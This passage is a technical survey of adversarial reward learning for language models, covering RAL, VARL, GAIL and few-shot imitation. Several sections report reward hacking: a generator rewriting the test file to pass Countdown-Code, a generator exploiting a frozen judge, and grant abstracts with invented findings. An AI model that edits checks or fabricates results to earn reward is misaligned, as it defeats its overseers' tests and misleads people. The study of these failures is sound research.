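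In the toy task, an ideal Init-SFT classifier compares the experts' probabilities with the untrained generator's. Its log-odds are 0.88 for "ab", 0.18 for "ba" and −0.92 for "aa". If the fine-tuned generator writes two texts and the program keeps the one the classifier scores higher, the result is "ab" 84% of the time, "ba" 15% and "aa" 1%. Selection therefore shifts the output further in the same direction as fine-tuning, past the experts' probabilities. Reinforcement learning overshot in the same way with the reward that Li, Vu and colleagues derived from two stages of fine-tuning.

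Init-SFT did best of the three when other reward models scored the selected answers. Sun and van der Schaar also had GPT-4 compare Init-SFT's selections with two alternatives.

| Init-SFT selection against | Task | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generator, no selection | Harmless | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuned generator, no selection | Helpful | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
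| Selection by a model trained on human preferences | Harmless | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Selection by a model trained on human preferences | Helpful | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The classifier was about as useful as a reward model that requires human comparisons, doing better on one task and worse on the other. But GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and may favour answers that resemble its own. The experiment also doesn't show that the generator could safely train on this reward. Wiliński and colleagues note that the method's derivation requires alternating updates to the discriminator and the generator, which were not part of the experiments.

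### RAL: the judge's probability as the only reward

Bou and colleagues trained the judge throughout and used its score as the generator's only reward. In their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), each prompt comes with one expert answer and no reasoning. Training repeats five steps.

1. The generator reasons about each prompt and writes a group of answers.
2. A program removes the reasoning. Answers in the wrong format get a reward of 0, and the judge never trains on them.
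3. The judge reads the prompt and one answer, then outputs "A" for an expert answer or "B" for a generated one. The probability of "A" is the reward.
4. GRPO updates the generator, including the way it reasons.
5. The judge trains on expert and generated answers with the true labels.

The generator never trains directly on the expert answers. TextGAIL mixed them into the generator's training, but doing so with a reasoning model would require experts to write out their reasoning too.

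In the fifth step, the judge's updates pause if its recent accuracy rises above a threshold, 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks, so that the generator can catch up. These pauses guard against the overly strong discriminator that Lu and colleagues warned about. A limit on consecutive pauses, usually 50, ensures that the judge still sometimes learns from the latest answers.

An ideal judge would do the job of a verifier on any task with a single right answer. Suppose the experts always give that answer and the generator gives it with probability $q$. The ideal judge's reward is then

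$$D^*(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1+q} & \text{if } y \text{ is right}\\[1.5ex] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The reward for a right answer falls from 0.91 when $q$ is 0.1 to 0.51 when $q$ is 0.95. GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels this change of scale, so the generator gets the same training signal as a verifier would give. How close a real judge trained on examples comes to this ideal is an open question.

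To find out, Bou and colleagues chose three tasks that have verifiers and withheld the verifiers from RAL's training. All models came from the Qwen3 family.

- In multiplication, the generator computes the product of two four-digit numbers. It has 0.6 billion parameters, and there are 20,000 expert answers.
- In Countdown-Code, it combines three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and writes the expression into a Python file. A second file tests the result. The generator has 1.7 billion parameters, and there are 15,000 expert answers, written by GPT-5.5.
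- In the chemistry task, it reads a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes ethanol as "CCO", and works out the formula, here C2H6O. The generator has 8 billion parameters, and there are about 18,000 expert answers.

| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier's reward times judge's reward | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
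| RAL, judge the same size as the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The multiplication and chemistry figures are accuracies. The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, which include 0.2 for each readable but wrong submission, so the share of puzzles solved is somewhat lower.

RAL's leads over the verifier on the first two tasks are within the margins of error, which are about 0.02 on each figure. RAL also trained for longer, because its judge has to learn the reward first. It is therefore fair to call RAL as good as a verifier. This is a better result than RARO's, which scored below training with a verifier on both of its tasks that had one.

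Fine-tuning did very poorly at multiplication, but its comparison with RAL was uneven. The expert answers contain no working, so the fine-tuned model learned to write the product immediately and did the same on the test, while RAL's generator could reason before answering. In the chemistry task, where a model can apparently learn to count the atoms without written reasoning, fine-tuning on the same answers beat every form of reinforcement learning by a wide margin.

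The chemistry task is also the only one where RAL clearly beat the verifier. Bou and colleagues suggest this is because a verifier provides no signal when all the answers in a group are wrong, while a judge can still score some of them higher than others. The judges did tend to give higher scores to answers closer to the right one, and larger judges did so more strongly. But the reward that multiplies the verifier's score by the judge's is also zero for every wrong answer, and it did as well as RAL with a judge of the same size. So groups with no right answer can't be the whole explanation, and some of the gap may be chance variation between training runs.

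### How a judge might learn to check answers

The judge labels an answer with a single token and no written reasoning, so a small model is unlikely to fully multiply two four-digit numbers first. It can start with simpler checks, such as whether the product of 1,234 and 5,678 ends in 2, because 4 times 8 is 32, and is close to 7 million. Once the generator's answers pass such checks, the judge can improve only by detecting subtler errors, such as wrong middle digits. Bou and colleagues expect adversarial training in general to form a similar curriculum, in which the judge first relies on superficial differences such as length and formatting, then has to use properties that matter more once the generator removes those differences.

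The three tasks make it easier for this idea to work. Their answers are so short that they contain little style to imitate, and the judge gets help beyond the expert answers. For multiplication, its prompt describes the expert answer as the exact product. For Countdown-Code, the prompt lists the rules for a valid solution and indicates whether the generator changed the test file. A program had also removed GPT-5.5's wrong solutions from the expert answers. Only the chemistry prompt doesn't define a right answer beyond the question itself.

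On Countdown-Code, results depended heavily on the judge's size. With small judges, the generator's results levelled off or got worse. A judge with 14 billion parameters brought the generator close to the verifier's result, and one with 32 billion, 19 times the generator's size, passed that result after 4,000 training steps. A smaller judge was enough for multiplication, where one with 1.7 billion parameters nearly matched the verifier after 2,000 steps. A large judge takes less compute to run than its size suggests because it writes only one token per answer, and developers can discard it after training.

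### Frozen and co-trained judges

Bou and colleagues tested whether a stronger model could replace a trained judge without any training of its own. They asked an 8-billion-parameter generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a subject, while all 5,000 expert abstracts came from medicine and biomedicine. In one run, RAL trained a 14-billion-parameter judge alongside the generator. In the other, the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, with its parameters frozen. Haiku compared each generated abstract with a real one and picked the one it judged to be real. They also told Haiku in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical.

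The generator's reward from Haiku rose steadily, but its abstracts became less varied and did not become biomedical. At the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on the Pacific oyster. They differed in wording and reported different invented measurements, so each looked plausible by itself. With RAL, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first, then recovered to about its starting level.

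Haiku compared only one pair at a time, so it could not detect that nearly every generated abstract was about oysters. A judge still in training would soon treat oysters as a sign of generated text and give abstracts about them a lower reward. Freezing the discriminator in the toy task risked the same kind of collapse.

The two runs differ in more than whether the judge was frozen, since Haiku is also a different model, compares two texts and gives a reward of either 0 or 1. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which introduced GAD, reports a closer comparison. The student learned to exploit a frozen discriminator, even though that discriminator had trained on the student's own answers. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

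RAL's most ambitious test used applications for biomedical research funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 32-billion-parameter generator wrote each project's abstract from its title alone. The judge had 235 billion parameters and was trained on almost 20,000 real abstracts. To stabilize training, Bou and colleagues kept including older generated abstracts in the judge's training and computed rewards with a slowly updated copy of the judge.

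Evaluators then received a title with two abstracts, one real and one generated, and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, so 50% would mean they were guessing. The human experts had or were pursuing a doctorate in a biomedical field, and the figures for language models are averages over five models.

| Source of the generated abstract | Human experts fooled | Language models fooled |
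|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same generator before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The experts couldn't distinguish RAL's abstracts from real ones, but the same generator had already fooled them 44% of the time before any training. RAL's figure has a margin of error of 9 points, so the human results are weak evidence of improvement. The language models are much harder to fool, and the gain from RAL is large and clear when they are the judges.

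An abstract can also sound like a successful application without real findings behind it. According to Bou and colleagues, the later abstracts contained better arguments, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings and experiments to test them. But the generator had no findings, so it made them up. For a project on kidney injury, it described mouse experiments in which a new treatment outperformed the most advanced drug in clinical development. Real abstracts report preliminary results too, and the judge cannot check either kind, so it can only reward the generator for including some. Bou and colleagues propose giving both models real results as a next step.

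### VARL: a judge behind a verifier

Damani and colleagues start from the opposite problem. A verifier can check whether an answer is right but ignores everything else about it, so they let a judge score the rest. Their method, verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), uses the reward

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf 1[\,y\text{ passes the verifier}\,]\cdot D\bigl(\phi(y),x\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the judge's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. A wrong answer gets 0 however human it looks. The judge therefore trains only on generated answers that pass, because its opinion of the others has no effect. Judge and generator start as copies of the same model, and the judge's updates stop whenever its accuracy exceeds 80%.

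The feature map $\phi$ determines what the judge reads. For programs, it only removes the generator's reasoning. For stories, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaces each story with a short description of its plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When Damani and colleagues gave the judge the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. The description removes such easy clues, but also removes everything else that the summarising model leaves out. PARED, a method by Wiliński and colleagues, restricts the judge further, to a few named properties of each answer.

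Adversarial methods often transform the judge's probability $D$ before using it as a reward. Damani and colleagues compared four choices in theory. The table shows the reward each would give for a passing answer at three levels of $D$.

| Reward | $D=0.01$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.99$ | Divergence minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | $\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]$ |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | One half of Jensen–Shannon |
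| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0.10 | 1 | 9.95 | Squared Hellinger |
| $D$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Vincze–Le Cam |

The first choice, the log-odds, does not work with a verifier. A correct answer that the judge classifies as generated would get −4.60, while a wrong answer gets 0, so the generator would earn more reward for a wrong answer. The second and third choices are never negative, but they have no upper limit, so a few answers with huge rewards can dominate an update. The plain probability avoids both problems because it always lies between 0 and 1. RAL also used it, because it was the most stable in practice.

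In the first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to repair faulty Python programs from programming contests, with 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. People usually change as little of a program as possible. Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy, but the model rewrote most programs from scratch despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy about as much, from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones.

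The second experiment used 25,000 stories from Reddit. No program can verify a story, so Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the verifier and judged whether the generated story was better than the human one. For the final evaluation, GPT-5.5 made the same judgment with a different prompt. VARL raised the share of generated stories judged better from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdict alone did slightly better, but the stories were more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which was rare in human stories and those from the other methods.

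The third experiment tested a flawed verifier using Countdown-Code, where the generator can also pass by rewriting the test file. With the verifier alone, a 3-billion-parameter model soon stopped solving puzzles and changed the tests instead. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, left cheating above 96% at every strength tested. The paper's explanation is that a submission with a doctored test still resembles the fine-tuned model's output token by token. VARL held cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training with a flawless verifier.

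Cheating appeared briefly under VARL, around step 30. Damani and colleagues suggest that once it became common, the judge learned to treat it as a sign of generated text. Multiplying the two scores matters because adding them would let a cheating answer keep its full point from the verifier even if the judge gave it zero. When they tested adding the scores, the generator cheated.

The generator cheated less often than the theory predicts. One demonstration in ten contained a doctored test, so an ideal judge would reward cheating whenever the generator did it less often than that. Loss of variety is usually a drawback, but here it probably helped keep the rate low, because a generator that has almost stopped cheating rarely produces an example of it for the judge to reward.

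### Can a judge learn what is correct?

Damani and colleagues also trained generators on the judge's score without the verifier, which is nearly the same method as RAL. On bug fixing, the edits became small and human-looking, but accuracy did not improve. On Countdown-Code, there was little cheating and no meaningful gain in accuracy. They conclude that style is easy to learn from demonstrations because it is directly visible, while correctness is only implicit. Bou and colleagues found the opposite on their version of Countdown-Code, though the two experiments differ in many ways.

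| Countdown-Code | Damani and colleagues, judge only | Bou and colleagues, largest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
| Judge | 3 billion | 32 billion |
| Training steps | about 120 | 4,000 to pass the verifier |
| Longest response | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Demonstrations | 10% cheat | all correct |
| Judge reads | both files in full | the expression, the rules, and whether the test changed |

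Bou and colleagues' results suggest judge size as the explanation, but it can't be the only one. Their smallest judge was no larger than its generator, and training with it still brought multiplication accuracy to 86%. RARO, which uses the same model as critic and generator, also raised accuracy on Countdown puzzles, although its critic reasons before deciding and has access to the expert's answer. A larger judge seems to raise the level at which learning stops, but it is less clear that learning requires one.

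Training length looks like the stronger explanation for Countdown-Code. Damani and colleagues trained on their 15,000 puzzles once, at 128 per step, which comes to about 120 steps. That was enough to triple the generator's accuracy with a verifier, which is right from the first step. A judge first has to learn what a correct answer looks like, which took thousands of steps in Bou and colleagues' experiments. If training does proceed as a curriculum, 120 steps may cover only the part where the judge learns about style.

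Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may have slowed learning further. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, and the judge scores them 0.50 and the wrong ones 0.45. Without the division, the generator's updates have weights of +0.025 and −0.025. With it, as in RAL, the weights are +1 and −1, so even a small difference in scores has a strong effect.

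Bug fixes are harder to judge than Countdown-Code answers, for reasons that longer training might not remove. Checking an expression takes a little arithmetic, and the prompt for RAL's judge included the rules. To check a repaired program, the judge has to predict from the code alone whether it will pass every test. A wrong repair may differ from a right one by a single character, and both look like code a person would write. Nobody has yet run RAL on this kind of task, or trained the judge-only version of VARL with a larger judge for several thousand steps.

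## Why a shortage of expert examples is a problem

The smallest set of expert texts in Bou and colleagues' experiments had 5,000 research abstracts, and many tasks have far fewer examples. Few-shot researchers often work with only 16 per class. In a 2023 paper on turning preferences into token-level rewards, Yang and colleagues argued that learning rewards from expert texts is not feasible in the few-shot setting.

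### The argument in four steps

In their review of earlier work, they name five methods that need abundant expert data for "supervised (pre-)training": inverse reinforcement learning as Shi and colleagues applied it to text, LeakGAN, the language-model discriminators for style transfer, RankGAN and SeqGAN. They write that this requirement makes all five infeasible with few or no examples. They add that RankGAN and SeqGAN use Monte Carlo rollouts, which can be computationally demanding and noisy.

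1. The reward comes from contrasting expert texts with generated ones, so a few expert texts give a poor reward.
2. The generator needs likelihood training on the same expert texts before reinforcement learning can start.
3. Rollouts take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.
4. The methods are therefore infeasible in the few-shot setting.

The conclusion depends on the first step, which Yang and colleagues don't state outright. If a handful of texts were enough to learn a good reward, developers could prepare the generator in some other way.

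### What a few expert texts leave out

In the toy task, the experts write "aa" 10% of the time, so the chance that $n$ expert texts include no "aa" is $0.9^n$. For "ba", which they write 30% of the time, it is $0.7^n$.

| Expert texts | No "aa" among them | No "ba" among them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 24% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 16 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | practically 0 |

Suppose a developer has four expert texts, three of them "ab" and one "ba". An ideal discriminator that compares these four with the untrained generator's texts gives the rewards in the last column.

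| Text | Reward from the experts' true probabilities | Reward from the four texts |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ba | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| aa | 0.29 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 0 |

The rewards for "ab" and "ba" are nearly right, but "aa" now gets the same reward as "bb", which the experts never write. Retraining the discriminator doesn't help. With the true probabilities, the reward for "aa" would recover as the generator wrote it less often, but with these four texts the reward stays at zero, so the generator learns never to write "aa".

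With longer texts, a discriminator has to rely on properties that expert texts share, and the same arithmetic applies to these properties. If one expert letter in ten opens with an apology, there is a 19% chance that a sample of 16 letters will contain no such opening, and a discriminator may then learn that apologies are a sign of generated text.

So the first step of the argument is sound, but it applies to supervised fine-tuning too. A generator that fits the same four texts perfectly by maximum likelihood never produces "aa" either. A shortage rules out discriminators in particular only if they need more expert texts than fine-tuning does.

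### How a discriminator overfits

With few expert examples, a discriminator can overfit, which means learning accidents of the training texts instead of what the experts have in common. Suppose it can check 100,000 yes-or-no properties of a text, and each property holds for half of all texts, whether experts or the generator wrote them. None of these properties helps distinguish expert texts from generated ones. But with 16 expert texts, we should expect about three properties to have the same answer for all 16 by chance. A discriminator that relies on one of these accepts every expert text and rejects half of the generated ones. With four expert texts, we should expect about 12,500 such coincidences, and with 50, practically none.

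The generator can then earn a higher reward by acquiring a property unrelated to quality, and the discriminator has to find another difference. With thousands of expert texts, this process can push the discriminator towards differences that matter. If there are only 16, the discriminator can also memorise them, and then the generator can get a high reward only by reproducing them.

Repetition makes it easier for the judge to memorise examples. In the experiment on biomedical abstracts, Bou and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps with 256 examples per judge update, about half of them real. The judge could therefore see each of the 5,000 real abstracts about 50 times. With only 16 real abstracts, it could see each one up to 16,000 times on the same schedule. ScratchGAN's discriminator overfitted when trained on the Penn Treebank, which contains far more text than 16 abstracts.

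Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, analysed the problem for GAIL, the adversarial method from robotics. They consider the largest difference that any discriminator of a given type could find between the average scores of expert and generated behaviour. A small difference in the training samples guarantees a small difference in general only up to certain error terms. One of these terms measures how well the discriminators can fit random labels, so it is larger for more flexible ones. Another depends on the number of samples $m$:

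$$12\,\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest score a discriminator can give, and the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$. Each sample is a single action in a single state, not a whole demonstration. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and we want 90% confidence, 16 samples give an error term of 5.2. The difference can never exceed 2, so the guarantee is uninformative. Reducing the error term to 0.2 takes about 10,800 samples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real systems can do much better.

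A simpler discriminator overfits less, but it may miss differences that matter. Xu and colleagues mention the extreme case of a discriminator that gives everything the same score, which can't overfit but also provides no training signal. In tests on three simulated robots, they limited the discriminator with a gradient penalty, which discourages scores that change steeply when the input changes slightly. A moderate penalty gave better results than none or a very strong one. Using fewer network layers, which should also help in theory, made no clear difference.

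### Does the generator need the expert texts too?

The second step held for most of the methods Yang and colleagues name. SeqGAN became unstable when its creators shortened its likelihood pretraining. Shi and colleagues likewise pretrained their generator on the same texts they used to learn the reward.

Pretrained models have largely removed the need to fine-tune the generator on expert examples first. RAL's generators, for example, never train on the expert answers. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned first for stories but not for bug fixing, because the human repairs didn't include the reasoning they wanted the generator to write. Yang and colleagues themselves start from pretrained models without fine-tuning on the task, and an adversarial method could do the same.

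But this works only if the pretrained model can already produce something worth rewarding. Yang and colleagues consider tasks where the initial model is weak, and the likelihood stage would still be useful there. A pretrained model also still depends on human writing. It needs fewer expert texts on the task at hand because it learned to write fluently from an enormous amount of other text.

### Rollouts use computing time, not expert texts

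The third step is correct about long texts, but it has nothing to do with how many examples are available. A developer with 16 expert texts can run as many rollouts as one with 16,000. It also applies to more methods than Yang and colleagues suggest, since LeakGAN and Shi and colleagues' method use rollouts too. But it no longer applies to all adversarial training, because RAL and VARL use GRPO, which compares finished answers.

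Rollouts could still matter more when examples are few, for two reasons. First, people often choose few-shot methods to save resources, so a method that needs little data but a lot of computation may not suit them. Second, a generator without likelihood training may rarely write anything good. If only 1% of its completions deserve a reward, 16 rollouts will include none of them 85% of the time. It would then take many more rollouts to tell a promising beginning from a hopeless one.

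Neither point matters much in the few-shot task that Yang and colleagues used, because its texts are only five tokens long. Sixteen rollouts from every token except the last would add only 160 tokens per text.

### What the experiments used, and what they needed

The table gives the number of expert texts in some of the main experiments from 2016 to 2026. It includes the five methods that Yang and colleagues name.

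| Method | Year | Expert texts |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 2016 | 695 folk tunes, 10,000 synthetic sequences, 16,394 poems |
| RankGAN | 2017 | 2,500 sentences from a play to 80,000 captions |
| LeakGAN | 2017 | 200,000 news sentences |
| Language models as discriminators | 2018 | 200,000 sentences in the cipher test |
| Shi and colleagues | 2018 | 10,000 synthetic sequences, 80,000 captions |
| ScratchGAN | 2019 | 300,000 news sentences to nearly 4 million from Wikipedia |
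| GAD | 2025 | 200,000 answers |
| RARO | 2025 | 40,000 poems to 131,000 puzzle solutions |
| VARL | 2026 | 22,000 bug fixes, 25,000 stories |
| RAL | 2026 | 5,000 research abstracts to 45,718 grant abstracts, almost 20,000 of which were used in training |

Even the 695 folk tunes are more than ten times the 64 training examples in a four-class few-shot task. The number of expert examples also did not fall much after pretrained models arrived. VARL and RAL used about as many expert texts as SeqGAN did ten years earlier, although on much harder tasks.

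But these figures don't show how many examples the methods needed, only how many researchers had. Finding the minimum requires an experiment that varies only the number of texts. Bou and colleagues instead varied the size of the judge and the length of training. Wulfmeier and colleagues did vary the number of texts, and inverse soft Q-learning avoided the overfitting that likelihood training showed on the smallest subsets. This counts against the argument, but inverse soft Q-learning has no discriminator to overfit, so the result is stronger evidence about inverse reinforcement learning than about adversarial training.

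Yang and colleagues offer no direct evidence for their conclusion, because they didn't run any of the five methods. In their few-shot experiments, they compared their method with fine-tuning and other ways of finding prompts. Their summarisation task had plenty of expert summaries, so they could have compared their method with SeqGAN or inverse reinforcement learning, but they used fine-tuning and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms instead.

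Their few-shot task could not have tested the conclusion anyway, because it has no expert prompts for a discriminator to learn from. The generator writes a short prompt, which a second language model uses to classify a text such as a film review. The 16 examples per class are texts with the correct labels, so they show what the second model should answer but not what a good prompt looks like. Labelling more reviews would not provide any expert prompts.

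A developer could collect human-written prompts as demonstrations, but a generator that imitated them perfectly would have done worse than Yang and colleagues' generator. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, written instructions led to 89.0% accuracy, while the prompts their generator found reached 92.6%. On AG News, where the task is to identify the topic of a news article, the best human-written prompt in their comparison reached 76.9% and their best version reached 83.3%. The task therefore lacks expert texts that a generator should imitate.

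So the fourth step clearly holds for tasks with no expert texts, but it is a plausible guess for tasks with a few.

### Robots that learn from a handful of demonstrations

The strongest evidence against the guess comes from simulated robots. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL with different numbers of expert trajectories, which are moment-to-moment recordings of what an expert did, each containing about 50 state-action pairs. The experts were programs trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning with the true reward. The table shows the results with the fewest trajectories tested for each task. Higher scores are better.

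| Task | Trajectories | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (an arm) | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

On Hopper, GAIL matched the expert after seeing about 200 of its actions. Behaviour cloning, the equivalent of likelihood training, barely got the robot moving with that little data and needed 25 trajectories to come close to the expert. GAIL also started from random networks, so it didn't need a first stage of imitation, which Ho and Ermon suggested adding only to make learning faster.

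GAIL needed few expert examples but a lot of practice. Training on Hopper took 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million in total, and training on the humanoid took 75 million. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) partly attributes GAIL's low need for expert examples to this practice. The discriminator is trained on as much of the program's own behaviour as necessary, so it can learn exactly what that behaviour looks like and how it differs from the expert's.

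GAIL clearly lost to behaviour cloning on Reacher. With four trajectories, it scored below the −43 of an arm that moves at random, and an entropy bonus raised its score only to −32. With 18 trajectories, behaviour cloning was still slightly ahead. Reacher may be the task most like text generation. The walking robots do the same thing in every episode, but the arm has to reach a different target each time, much as a language model has to answer a different prompt.

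### Does theory favour adversarial imitation?

Xu and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for GAIL's success. They derived upper limits on how far a program can fall short of the expert. The limit grows with the square of the task's length for behaviour cloning, but only in proportion to the length for GAIL. In their tests with three expert trajectories, behaviour cloning fell behind GAIL as they gave distant rewards more weight. With many trajectories, behaviour cloning was competitive.

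They stress that this doesn't make GAIL better overall. The two limits start from different kinds of error. For behaviour cloning, the error is the average mistake in situations the expert encountered. For GAIL, it is the difference between all the situations and actions of the program and those of the expert, so it already includes the effects of earlier mistakes. This second error is harder to make small, and part of GAIL's advantage comes from assuming that training has made it small.

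*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* later removed much of the remaining gap. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, it proves that maximum-likelihood training on $n$ demonstrations falls short by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log\bigl(2|\Pi|/\delta\bigr)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the range of the total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the model could represent. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. It can enter through $R$, if every step earns a reward, and through $|\Pi|$, if the model has separate parameters for each step. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so when every token earns a reward, the limit grows only in proportion to the length, as it does for GAIL.

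The paper also proves that no method can improve on this in general, even if it knows exactly how the environment works and can ask the expert for advice during training. GAIL, which has neither advantage, can still need fewer demonstrations on particular tasks, as it did with the walking robots, but the theory gives no reason to expect this on every task. The result assumes, however, that the model can represent the expert exactly.

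Experts who act differently in the same situation are harder to learn from. With $n$ demonstrations from them, the shortfall can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so reducing it tenfold may take 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10. Writers are like this because two good letters for the same purpose rarely have the same wording.

The paper's experiments included a walking robot, an Atari game and a language task, which was to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Longer episodes did not make the imitator worse on the robot or the game, but it did get worse on the language task as the sequences grew longer. The paper's explanation is that longer sequences require a more complicated expert. If so, longer kinds of writing may need more demonstrations because there is more to learn, even if errors don't accumulate.

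### Why text is different

Text methods have used thousands of demonstrations, while GAIL needed four. The amount of practice can't explain this difference, because a language model can generate as much text as its developers can pay for. A text discriminator, like GAIL's, therefore has all the examples it needs of the generator's behaviour, but it lacks examples of the expert's.

Four trajectories contain more information about hopping than four letters do about letter writing. Hopper's state is a list of 11 numbers, and the robot returns to nearly the same state with every hop, so two hundred recorded actions can cover most of the situations it will meet. Zeng and colleagues point out that text generation is shaped like a tree, because once two texts differ in a single token, they never reach the same state again. An expert text therefore directly shows what to do only at the points along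 its own branch. A generator also can't return to an earlier branch, whereas a robot that stumbles can learn to get back to a position the expert has shown.

The robots' test was also easier. Ho and Ermon measured how well the robot ran, so learning one good way of running was enough for a full score. A generator that learned only "ab" would pass a similar test. Methods for text are also supposed to reproduce the variety in the experts' examples, and a small sample is most likely to leave out rare but valid choices such as "aa".

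Pretraining may bring text closer to the robots' situation. A pretrained judge can recognise that two differently worded letters make the same request, so it can compare texts by a moderate number of meaningful properties and learn about many texts from one example. It only has to learn from the expert texts which of those properties the experts favour, which should take fewer examples than SeqGAN's discriminator needed. But a large judge is also better at memorising 16 texts, and the experiments with RAL never used fewer than 5,000, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

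## Methods designed for few examples

A developer with only a handful of expert texts needs another way to tell which generated texts are good. The developer can use a metric to rank the generator's own samples, restrict a discriminator to a few chosen properties of the text, or use each expert text in many comparisons during training. A much simpler alternative to all three is to put the examples in a language model's prompt, without any training.

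### Task metrics instead of expert texts

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, took the reward from task metrics, so the training texts no longer had to be good. Their method treats a language model's logits as soft Q-values, as later work did to extract rewards from likelihood-trained models. Here the reward is known, and training has to find the logits. If a text $y$ gets a single reward $R(y)$ when it is finished, and later rewards are not discounted, the best generator satisfies

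$$V(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})=R(y)-\sum_{l=t}^{T}\log\pi(y_l\mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})$$

at every position $t$, where $V$ is the soft value of the text so far. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, so the final reward affects every token directly, without rollouts. The equation holds for texts from any source, so the generator can learn from existing texts as well as its own.

In one test, the generator had to write a sentence that follows logically from a given one. Here "limited good data" meant many bad examples rather than a few good ones. A classifier gave the 50,000 training examples an average probability of 50% of following from the given sentence, and gave more than two in five a probability below 20%. With rewards for logical validity and fluency, soft Q-learning produced valid sentences more often than likelihood training did at the same level of variety. In another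 test, the generator learned, without any expert prompts, to write prompts that steer a small GPT-2 model towards a topic.

Guo, Tan and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that models pretrained by maximum likelihood were hard to fine-tune with this method. This is a serious limitation because nearly all generators are now pretrained this way.

### Token rewards from a ranking

In 2022, Mingkai Deng and colleagues introduced RLPrompt, a method that uses reinforcement learning to write prompts for few-shot classification. Yang and colleagues built on its code and added a way to turn a ranking of whole texts into a reward for each token.

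The generator writes several texts, and a metric ranks them. A reward model then learns a score between 0 and 1 for each token, given the text before it, so that the combined scores agree with the ranking. Let $e_k$ be the combined score of the text in place $k$ out of $K$. The Plackett–Luce model gives the ranking the probability

$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}\exp(e_i)}$$

This is the probability of picking the top text first, then the second from those that remain, and so on. The reward model is trained to maximise the logarithm of this probability. When there are only two texts and the scores are added up, this is the usual loss for human preferences. Unlike RankGAN's ranking, this ranking needs no human texts.

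Yang and colleagues tried four ways of combining the token rewards $r_t$. A sum favours long texts. If every token has a reward of 1, a text of 15 tokens scores 15 and a text of five tokens scores 5. The average, multiplied by the mean length $C$ of the texts in the ranking, gives both texts a score of 10. The soft maximum, $C\beta\log\sum_t\exp(r_t/\beta)$, gives more weight to the best tokens, which suits tasks where one key word decides the outcome. The soft minimum replaces $\beta$ with $-\beta$ and gives more weight to the worst tokens.

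The soft maximum and soft minimum are less distinctive than their names suggest. With $\beta=2$, the value used in the experiments, the best possible token has at most 1.65 times the weight of the worst. Both functions still depend on length. For $T$ tokens with the same reward $r$, the soft maximum is $C(r+2\log T)$ and the soft minimum is $C(r-2\log T)$, so the soft maximum favours long texts and the soft minimum favours short ones.

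Suppose the generator in the toy task writes "ab", "ba" and "bb", and the metric ranks them in that order. Here are two reward models that fit the ranking equally well when we add up their scores.

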